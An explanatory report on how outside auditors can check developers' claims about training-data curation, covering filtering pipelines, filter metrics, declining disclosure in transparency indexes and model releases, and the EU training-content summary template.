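# What Outside Auditors Can Verify About Training Data Curation From Public Model Reports

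## What data curation is and what it takes to check a claim about it

Data curation is the process of turning collected text into the corpus a language model trains on. The model learns to predict text mostly during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses trillions of words of web pages, papers and computer code. The developer decides where the text comes from, how to clean it, which documents to drop, how to handle duplicates and how much of each source to use.

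Developers describe these decisions in model reports, which here include technical reports, model cards, system cards and any other public document a developer issues about a model. Some reports make data-level safety claims, which are claims that something done to the training data makes the model safer. For example, a developer might say it removed text useful for biological weapons. An outside auditor is anyone not employed by the developer who tries to check such a claim. Because the corpus usually stays private, the auditor has to start from the developer's description. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, in a year when the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100.

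### From crawl to corpus

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example of a modern pipeline because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts, and the data and code are also published. Other developers order the steps differently.

Curation begins with a crawl, an automated sweep of the web that saves pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of such sweeps. They also ran their own crawler for academic PDFs, which followed site owners' crawling instructions and did not bypass paywalls. The natural record of this step is a list of snapshots, dates and sites, but an auditor can learn little from it alone. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that a developer who names Common Crawl has not yet disclosed which material they selected from it or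 how they changed it.

A saved web page contains menus, advertisements and formatting code, so extraction software has to find the main text. Ettinger and colleagues used Resiliparse. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the developers preferred Trafilatura because it removed more menu text and boilerplate. Two teams that start with the same snapshots but use different extractors will get different text, and every later filter acts on that text. An auditor who wants to repeat the work needs the tool's name, version and settings.

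The next step is language identification. A classifier, a small program that sorts documents into categories, predicts each document's language and gives a confidence score. The developer chooses which languages to keep and the minimum score. *CuraWeb* (2026) kept web documents that scored above 0.5 for English. A developer could give the cut-off and the number of rejected documents in one line of a model report.

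Quality filtering removes far more than its name suggests. The Olmo team first used simple rules to drop pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, or contained repeated text or stock spam phrases. These rules, the language filter and a blocklist of spam and adult sites together removed 84.6 percent of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion. The team later scored the remaining documents with a classifier trained to tell chat conversations and written explanations from ordinary web text. "Quality" here means resemblance to those conversations and explanations, so the record should include them as well as the classifier. The JoyAI developers scored documents for safety alongside accuracy, coherence, grammar and several other properties. If a developer drops documents based on a combined score and doesn't keep the separate scores, nobody can later work out how many were dropped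 for safety reasons.

Deduplication removes copies. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document, and identical documents have identical hashes. Removing exact copies cut the Olmo web pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies then cut it to 9.8 billion, and removing passages that recur across the corpus cut it to 9.7 billion. The developer decides how similar two documents must be and which copy to keep, and can log both these settings and the document counts. The order of steps matters to an auditor because the documents a safety filter removes are a 26 times smaller share of the 252.6 billion documents at the start than of the 9.7 billion at the end.

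Safety filtering removes documents that contain unwanted content, such as sexual material, personal data or instructions for weapons. Defining that content can be difficult. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to drop PDFs that exposed private individuals, but a name next to an employer is harmless on a conference paper and sensitive on a bank statement. They used one language model to look for personal information and another to identify the type of document, then removed PDFs that combined personal information with a type not meant for the public. These made up 4.9 percent of the PDFs at that point. A developer could keep records of the written definition, the filter and the counts for each category, along with the removed documents. In *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a project on search models, the developers deleted nothing at the filtering stage. They marked each of about 1.4 billion text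 pairs with its filter results and applied the filters only when training began, which left 665 million pairs. An auditor of such a pipeline could read what the filters rejected as well as what they kept. However, a developer may have good reason not to keep rejected text about weapons.

Mixing sets the proportion of training data that comes from each source. Web pages made up 87 percent of the Olmo pool, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read), but 76 percent of the final mix, while code rose from about 1.5 to 6.9 percent. The team chose these proportions by training many small models on different blends and using the results to predict which blend would work best. They also repeated web pages that scored high for quality up to seven times and dropped low-scoring ones. A dangerous document that gets past the filter and scores well may therefore appear in training several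 times, and the Olmo mix gives extra weight to science and technology, where such a document would probably be found. An auditor could see this risk from a table of sources, proportions and repetitions, but a count of dangerous documents taken before mixing would understate it.

After the main training run, developers usually add shorter stages with higher-quality data. Olmo 3 had a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens with long documents. Sources that the team labels as synthetic, meaning written by other models, make up about 57 percent of the midtraining mix. For one of them, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. A filter on the web crawl does not apply to what a generating model adds from what it learned in its own training, so the record for synthetic data has to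 include the generating model, the prompts, the source texts and any filter on the output.

### Five things a checkable claim states

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. A hypothetical model report might include the sentence "We filtered harmful content." That would be true if the developer had deleted a single page, so almost no evidence could show it to be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that verification has limited value when a company makes only trivial claims like this one.

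To be checkable, the sentence has to state its target, its rule, the amount removed, the residual (the targeted documents still in the corpus after filtering), and the model and training stages it covers. The right-hand column below gives a version, also invented, that includes all of these.

| Element | "We filtered harmful content" | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Harmful content", undefined | Laboratory methods for making a pathogen more transmissible, under a published definition |
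| Rule | "Filtered" | A published keyword list, then a published classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Amount removed | Missing | 0.3 percent of documents, counted after deduplication |
| Residual | Missing | 2 targeted documents in a random sample of 100,000 retained ones |
| Model and stages | Missing | Version 1 of the named model; pretraining and midtraining, including synthetic data |

Each element prevents a developer from making a claim that holds up even when dangerous text remains in the training data. If the claim doesn't specify a target, the developer can respond to any discovery of dangerous text by saying that the filter was never meant to catch it. If it doesn't specify the training stages, it can be true of a carefully filtered main corpus while the danger remains in an unfiltered midtraining mix.

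Actual model reports fall between the two columns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names personal data and sexual content as targets of safety filtering and describes the rule as "automated filtering", but gives no quantities. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) refers to "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny" and specifies a filter for personal and other sensitive data.

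Research papers show that fuller disclosure is possible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering out text that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. The stricter of its rules removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents for pretraining and 9.36 percent of those for the shorter stage that followed. The paper also identifies the models trained on the filtered data and covers the evaluation of the filters in an appendix. All of this would fit in a paragraph of a model report, but developers have little outside prompting to write it. The transparency index of Wan and colleagues has three indicators on data processing, which are described as covering its methods, purpose and techniques, with no mention of the amount removed or the residual.

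### How to measure a filter

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, and a filter is meant to remove 20 of them. The filter removes 50 documents, including 15 of those 20.

The removal rate, the share of all documents that the filter removes, is 5 percent. Recall is the share of targeted documents that the filter catches, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that belonged to the target, here 15 of 50, or 30 percent. The residual is the 5 targeted documents left behind.

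A worse filter might also remove 50 documents but catch only 2 of the 20. Its removal rate would still be 5 percent, but its recall would be 10 percent and its residual would be 18. A reader who knows only the removal rate cannot tell these filters apart.

Raising recall usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than miss targeted documents, which favors recall but also removes some harmless biology text. Precision is easier to measure, since someone can read a sample of what the filter removed. To measure recall and the residual, someone has to look for rare documents in everything that stayed, and the rarer the documents are, the larger the sample they must read. Even one targeted document per million would amount to 9,700 documents in a web pool the size of Olmo 3's.

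### What an auditor can get at

Auditors often classify access as black-box (they can only query the model) or white-box (they can inspect its inner workings). These terms are misleading for questions about data because writers disagree on whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats white-box access as typically excluding it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with code, documentation and internal findings. Under this scheme, an auditor with complete access to the model still cannot evaluate the data.

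What an auditor can check depends on which of three levels of access they have. With public documents only, an auditor can see which of the five elements a claim contains and whether it is consistent with the developer's other statements. With documents plus the model, the auditor can also test what the model has learned or memorized, either through an interface or on downloaded weights (the numerical parameters produced by training). Weights allow closer measurement and further training, but they do not come with the corpus. None of the 27 open-weight entries that Islam and Zaman examined met the criterion for data replicability. With confidential access to data and code, the auditor can run the filter, read samples and count. The extent of this access varies. In the audit scheme of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, auditors at the lowest level of assurance work from the company's own attestations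 about training, and they receive subsets of the training data only from the next level up.

Where a developer publishes the corpus, as the Olmo team did, anyone can do much of what would otherwise require confidential access.

### Stated, consistent, replicable, verified

A claim is merely stated when the developer's statement is the only evidence for it. It is consistent with the evidence when someone has run a test that could have contradicted it and did not. If an auditor asks a model virology questions and it answers no better than chance, a good filter would explain the result, but so would a small model, a corpus that never contained much virology, or later training that taught the model to hold back.

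A claim is replicable when outsiders have the input, code and settings they need to rerun the filter and compare the counts. Matching counts would show that the rule removes what the developer reported. They would not show the filter's recall, which is the share of unwanted documents it catches, because a keyword list that misses some of those documents will miss them again on every run.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. For a data-level safety claim, that takes an independent party with evidence on all five elements, including evidence that the corpus being examined is the one the model trained on. That match is easy to overlook even in the most open releases. Ettinger and colleagues note that their published training mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement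 might verify a claim that the public could not replicate, and a replicable claim remains unverified until someone checks it.

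## How disclosure of pretraining data has changed across model releases

In its 2020 report on GPT-3, OpenAI named the sources of the model's pretraining data and gave each source's share of the training text. Meta did the same in February 2023 for Llama 1, the first in its series of downloadable models. Islam and Zaman list the Llama 1 mixture: 67 percent Common Crawl, 15 percent C4 (a public dataset of cleaned Common Crawl text), 4.5 percent each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5 percent arXiv scientific preprints, and 2 percent from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

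A month later OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 and declined to describe the training data, citing competition and safety. Meta kept describing its data, but in less detail. For Llama 2, in July 2023, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, a year later, it gave proportions again, this time by type of content: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. For Llama 4 it published no technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

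If Meta had claimed that it removed text useful for making biological weapons from the training data for each of these models, a reader of the Llama 1 report could have asked whether the filter ran on the preprints, the books, and C4, which Meta had not cleaned itself. A reader of the Llama 3.1 proportions would know that half the text was "general knowledge" but not how much of it was scientific papers.

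In a 2024 study cited by Islam and Zaman, Xu and Mustafaraj found that OpenAI's documentation for its GPT models had become clearer about the models' limitations and uses but more opaque about their development.

### Reasons for saying less

Wan and colleagues report that for 27 of the 100 items in their 2025 transparency index, Anthropic called the information proprietary and said it withheld it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." A data recipe can be expensive. IBM told the same researchers that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on data processing and $2 million on the final pretraining run.

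Copyright gives developers another reason to withhold details of their training data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, point out that a company may face liability if its data turn out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material, so a list of sources can become evidence against it. Wan and colleagues also think that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The German developer Aleph Alpha said German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it had nothing to show outsiders. If so, auditors could not inspect that corpus later, even if the company cooperated.

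Google withholds information about training data for security reasons. It told Wan and colleagues that disclosure could help people poison the data by planting text where a developer is likely to collect it, in order to change how a model behaves. This worry is reasonable for websites that a developer plans to crawl again, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a list of old snapshots, and weaker still for a count of the documents a filter removed. Copyright is also a weak reason to withhold that count, because it doesn't include the names of sources. Concern about competitors could in principle justify withholding almost anything.

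Wan and colleagues doubt that industry-wide pressures explain the secrecy, because companies under those pressures behave so differently. IBM earned every available point for disclosing what went into its model, including data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM may have risked less by disclosing, though, because it sells mainly to other businesses, which want assurances about what they are buying, and its $10 million model is small. Its example shows that a commercial developer can describe its data in full, but is weaker evidence of how much a company whose main product is a frontier model would lose by doing so.

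### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These comparisons come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general model that other products build on.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each indicator that its public disclosures about its flagship model satisfy, whether or not the disclosed practice is a good one. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle their differences, and then the company can contest the result.

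Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* presents the index's first edition, which scored ten developers based on public information. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon lowest, with 12 for Titan Text.

In the second edition, of May 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and their team kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen of the 19 developers they contacted did so, and the average score rose to 58. Much of that rise came from information that developers made public for the first time through this process, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per developer and added 14.2 points to the average score. Data scores improved less than those for most subjects. Developers earned 34 percent of the points for data, up from 20 percent, but only one entrant, the BigCode project with Hugging Face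 and ServiceNow, earned points for disclosing the copyright status of its data, the data's licenses, or the personal information in it. Scores for access to the data fell from 20 percent to 7 percent.

For the December 2025 edition, the team rewrote most of the indicators and contacted 23 companies. Only seven, or 30 percent, agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports themselves for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The 13 companies averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

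Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the developer acquired it, including which five public datasets contributed the most text and whether the company's crawler lets websites opt out. Three cover processing. The last five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any independent party has direct access to the data, and whether an outsider could replicate it. Companies earned an average of 15 percent of the points on those five, the lowest result for any major topic, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. Five companies disclosed the size of their data, more than met any of the other four indicators. On acquisition the average was 31 percent, and OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney each earned 10 percent or less. IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and also the only one to give outsiders access.

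### What the fall from 58 to 40 measures

Both the indicators and the set of companies changed between 2024 and 2025, so the drop does not mean that the same companies disclosed nearly a third less about the same things.

Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, often to make them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a loose description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points.

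The change in which companies were scored had a larger effect on the average. The published scores of the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged under 22, and the developers that left included two of the three highest scorers of 2024.

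Even among the nine companies, scores moved in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports compiled by the researchers scored on average about half as high as reports that companies wrote themselves. Mistral had also switched its flagship from a downloadable model to a closed one.

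Wan and colleagues therefore looked for facts that a company had disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025, and found several. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers in both years, had given the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its next flagship model. These cases are better evidence than the average that disclosure has declined, but there are too few of them to measure by how much.

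The index is more reliable evidence of how much companies disclose than of how disclosure has changed. Training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions, even though the indicators changed and the information was gathered sometimes by the researchers and sometimes by the companies. Stanford CRFM's page for the index lists no edition after December 2025. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about data because the EU now requires a public summary of training content.

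### What carries over from one release to the next

The index tracks companies, and a company can change its flagship model from year to year. Islam and Zaman tracked models instead, in an audit published in October 2026. They applied 24 indicators from the 2025 index to the pretraining of 41 releases from 17 model families. Fifteen of these indicators concern the data's sources, processing and contents. The others mostly concern computing power and training methods.

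All 41 releases are downloadable, which excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude. The auditors classed 27 as open-weight, meaning the developer released the model but little of what went into it. They classed the other 14 as open-source, meaning the developer also provided substantial access to training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them.

The mean score was 8.90 out of 24. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and open-source releases 16.07, and the highest open-weight score (10) was below the lowest open-source score (14). Part of this gap is built in, because releasing code and data earns a model points and also places it in the open-source group, so the results for individual data indicators are more informative.

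| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing method | 14 | 14 |
| All processing methods used | 10 | 14 |
| How each method works | 6 | 14 |
| How it acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Proportions of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Proportions of subject areas | 0 | 3 |
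| Enough detail to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| A named outside party with access | 0 | 0 |

Most open-weight developers disclosed how much text they used, and about half explained why they processed it. Fewer than a quarter explained how each processing method worked, which is what an auditor would need to know about a safety filter. The auditors applied the criteria literally, as the last row shows. Anyone can download the Olmo corpus, but the indicator requires the developer to name an independent party with access.

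Islam and Zaman compared each release with the next one in its model family to see whether disclosure lasted. Ten families had more than one release, which gave 24 comparisons. The disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

| Family | Scores out of 24, in order of release |
|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon (first models, 2, Mamba, H1) | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
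| Gemma (1, 2, 3) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen (1, 2, 2.5, 3) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi (1.5, 3, 4, 4 mini multimodal) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek (LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash) | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral (7B, Mixtral, Ministral 3) | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (1, 2, 3) | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (first model, V2) | 17, 15 |
| Marin (8B, 32B) | 16, 16 |

Across these comparisons, releases lost 38 points that their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones. In the auditors' table of changes, the 15 data indicators account for 25 of the losses and 17 of the gains, so disclosure about data shrank on balance.

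Llama's scores suggest a partial recovery. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, Meta lost seven points, including those for how it acquired data, its largest public sources and all three processing indicators. It gained three, one of them for the proportions of languages. With Llama 3.1 it regained all three processing points but lost the one for languages, because it described a tool that recognizes 176 languages without saying how much of the corpus each made up. Meta never resumed naming its sources, and its points for acquisition fell from 2 to 1 to 0 over the three releases. One would expect this pattern if copyright were the main deterrent to disclosure, since a list of sources would help a plaintiff much more than a description of deduplication. However, Islam and Zaman did not investigate motives.

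DeepSeek's score declined more steadily. Its first three releases each scored 6, partly because the later two could rely on the first one's documentation. V3 lost the points for listing processing methods and explaining their purpose, but gained one for describing hardware. V3.2 lost the hardware point, and V4-Flash lost the point for saying whether the model was derived from an earlier one. From V3 onward, corpus size was the only data indicator DeepSeek satisfied. An auditor who wants to know how DeepSeek filtered the data for V4-Flash can read what it wrote about its first model, but DeepSeek has not stated that the description still applies.

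OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but six indicators changed between them. The Allen Institute for AI gained points for describing its crawler, the subject areas of its data, and its hardware. It lost points on disclosing how much computing power the final run used, who provided that computing power, and which earlier models OLMo 3 derived from. Disclosure about data therefore improved even though the total score stayed the same.

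A developer lost a point when nothing the auditors could apply to the newer model met the standard, even if the developer had not withdrawn a document or stopped a practice. The auditors accepted an older description only if the developer said that it still held, so a team that filtered its data the same way but did not mention it would score zero. For an auditor, the effect is much the same as if the team had changed its methods. Islam and Zaman recommend that each new release identify which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed.

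The scoring also gives no partial credit. Meta reported how much Llama 3.1's training data overlapped with some of the tests used to evaluate it, but got no credit because it did not cover every test. No release in the sample earned that point.

The audit could overstate the decline. The auditors scored the documentation available in 2026 rather than at each model's release, so older releases had more time to accumulate it. Some comparisons are also between different kinds of models. The last Phi release is a small multimodal model, and one of the Falcon releases uses a different architecture from the others.

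The choice of models has the opposite effect. Islam and Zaman selected the sample themselves and normally required a technical report, so they tended to leave out the worst-documented releases. Llama 4, for which Meta published no report, is not among the 41 models. If it were, the Llama series would probably not end with a rise in disclosure.

ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed a score for each indicator, and both authors then checked every score. The second author reviewed records that the first had already checked, so they did not judge independently and could not calculate how often they would have agreed. Occasional one-point errors would have little effect on the gap between 5.19 and 16.07, but they could easily change the count of rises and falls, since five of the 11 falls were of a single point.

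### Training data behind the models people download

Islam and Zaman gave every release the same weight, regardless of how widely it was used. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, weighted models by downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators read each model's documentation and recorded whether the developer had named the training datasets and whether those datasets were public.

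Up to 2022, models with named and public training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads. Their share fell to 58.5 percent in 2023, 53.5 percent in 2024 and 39.8 percent in 2025. Over the same period, models with no information about their training data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent of downloads, and in 2025 they overtook the first group.

This decline is steeper than in either of the other studies, but it reflects more than pretraining disclosure. Many popular models are adapted from other models, and for these the annotators considered only the data used in the adaptation. Under their instructions, for example, a model built on Google's BERT counts as "not disclosed" if the person who adapted it mentions no additional data, even though BERT's own training data are public.

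That rule matters more in the later years because much of what people now download from the site is repackaged, often by volunteers who compress large models to run on ordinary computers. Compressed models grew from 3.8 percent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Compression may require no new training data, so some models counted as undisclosed may have had no new data to disclose. The rule can also overstate disclosure, because a model adapted with a public dataset counts as fully disclosed even if the original developer kept the pretraining data secret.

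The types of model people downloaded also changed. In the early years most downloads were of small models for classifying or searching text, but by 2025 large text generators had a much bigger share. Some of the fall may therefore reflect users moving to kinds of model whose developers had always disclosed less. Longpre and colleagues do not separate these effects, so their figures don't measure how much any particular developer reduced its disclosure. The figures do describe what a typical user faces. To learn what a compressed copy of a Llama model was trained on, for example, a user has to trace it back to the original and rely on whatever Meta published about that release.

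## What the law now makes developers publish about training data

The European Union and California now require developers to publish some of the information that companies such as OpenAI and Meta had stopped volunteering. Since August 2025, the EU has required anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. California has required a similar summary since January 2026, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging that law in court.

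Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued on July 24, 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the reasoning behind it. Under the act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and it exists mainly to help people enforce their legal rights, especially copyright. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the act's other documentation duties but not from this one.

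The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed other parts of the act, including its rules for high-risk systems, but kept this enforcement date, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. If they can't recover some of the information for these older models without disproportionate effort, they may say so and explain the gap.

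A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. It can also demand information directly from developers, and it first did so on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

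### The template, field by field

The first part of the template identifies the developer, the model and the date the model went on the EU market. The developer then describes the languages and types of content in the data and picks a size band for each medium. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. The sizes are for the data after processing, and the developer doesn't have to say how much there was beforehand, so a reader cannot work out what share the filters removed.

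The second part covers sources, starting with public datasets. A developer must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning any that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data used for its medium. A general description is enough for the rest. Some of the sources that matter most for safety may fall below this threshold. The arXiv preprints used to train Llama 1 would have, since Meta reported their share as 2.5 percent. If a developer used only part of a large dataset, it must also describe in general terms how it selected that part, so a company that filtered Common Crawl could describe its filter.

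For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer only has to say whether it has such licenses and which media they cover. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

The template requires more detail about web pages that the developer collected itself. The developer must name its crawler, explain how the crawler treats paywalls and site owners' instructions, give the collection period and describe the kinds of sites it visited. It must also list the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a site that isn't on the list. The list also leaves out sites whose content the developer got through a public dataset, so a developer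 that took all its web text from Common Crawl would have no domains to report.

Two further fields cover user data and synthetic data. The developer must say whether it trained on data from people's use of its models or other products, and which products those were. For synthetic data, it must name any models on the market that generated it and give some information about the others. It doesn't have to report models it used only to clean or label data, which would include a classifier that removes dangerous text.

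In the last part, on data processing, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and what it did to avoid or remove illegal content. It can add anything else in an optional field.

### Two completed summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model went on the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 23, the day of the model's release.

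| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no version | Common Crawl, no version; unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
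| Top domains | Categories of site, such as research repositories and government resources | Categories of site, plus ".com, .org, and .net" |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Chats and coding sessions of users who allow it or send feedback |
| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Types of model, no names |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" four kinds of filter | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

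The crawler names are the easiest answers to check. A crawler normally identifies itself to each site it visits, so a site owner can search the server logs for GPTBot or ClaudeBot. OpenAI also publishes the network addresses its crawler uses, which helps owners recognize other crawlers using its name. Owners can also use the logs to check the dates. If an owner found visits from ClaudeBot before March 2024, Anthropic would have to explain whether it used those pages. However, the logs don't show whether a page the crawler visited passed the filters and entered the corpus.

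Outside auditors can question OpenAI's start date without seeing any logs. OpenAI says it began crawling in March 2013, but the company was founded in December 2015. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure says it began collecting data around 2018. OpenAI may have been counting the age of the pages, or older crawls that it got from someone else, but it doesn't explain the 2013 date in the summary.

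The answers about user data are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI ticked "no" for data from users' interactions with the AI model and "yes" for data from its other products, but its examples of those products were ChatGPT and Codex, through which people use OpenAI's models. The answers are consistent if "the model" means GPT-6 Astra alone, which had no public users yet, but someone who read only the first answer would get the wrong impression.

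An outsider cannot check "more than 10 trillion tokens" without seeing the data, and would learn little from confirming it, since that range includes both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. If OpenAI and Anthropic had said which Common Crawl snapshots they used, anyone could download the same pages and see what the companies started with, though not which pages they kept.

Neither company listed its top domains. The Commission's example of the format is "example.com", but Anthropic gave only the endings ".com, .org, and .net". OpenAI's categories include academic, research and patent repositories, so it evidently collected scientific text, but an auditor couldn't tell whether it crawled a particular archive of virology papers.

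OpenAI's description of its measures against illegal content is almost impossible to disprove. OpenAI says they "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching against known illegal files, and classifiers, which would be true even if it had used only one of the four. Anthropic says it did take measures, but gives no more detail about them than the few words in the table.

OpenAI also says its answers about the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. It can say this in advance because the answers are so broad. The Commission requires an update when further training changes what belongs in the summary, but a developer could add trillions of tokens to a corpus like this one and still tick the same box for data quantity.

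### Dangerous text that is legal

The field on illegal content is the only mandatory one about removing harmful material. The European Commission gives child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized use of copyrighted works as examples. A guide to building a bomb might count as terrorist content, but a published paper on what makes a virus more transmissible would not, even though a developer might remove it to make a model safer. A developer could therefore give the same answer in this field whether it removed every such paper or kept them all.

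Even for illegal content, the developer doesn't have to say how many documents it removed, how many it missed, or how many harmless ones it removed by mistake. Of the five elements of a checkable claim, the template requires only part of the last, the name of the model. The law partly supplies the target by defining illegal content, but the developer can give a general description instead of the rule. The summary covers every stage of training, but the developer doesn't have to say which stages it filtered, so it could leave its synthetic data unfiltered without reporting it.

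A developer could describe its safety filtering in the optional field at the end of the summary. OpenAI wrote "N/A" there and Anthropic wrote "Not applicable". Elsewhere in its summary, OpenAI says several times that it filtered data for "quality and safety", but it doesn't define safety. Developers that describe removing dangerous text tend to do so in system cards, which don't follow a legal template.

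The Commission left out these details deliberately. It explains that the template keeps "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential and requires specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights. This makes sense for a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book, but it is less suitable for safety research, even though the Commission lists the study of risks and harms from training data among the summary's purposes.

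### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether a developer gives its name or whether it gives contact details. An answer gets 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient, and none otherwise. The researchers then weight each score by the question's importance.

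They average the results into two letter grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it. They count optional fields as mandatory and exclude fields that don't apply to a model.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries as of December 2, 2026. The lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating 16. The grades below range from some of the best to the worst.

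| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
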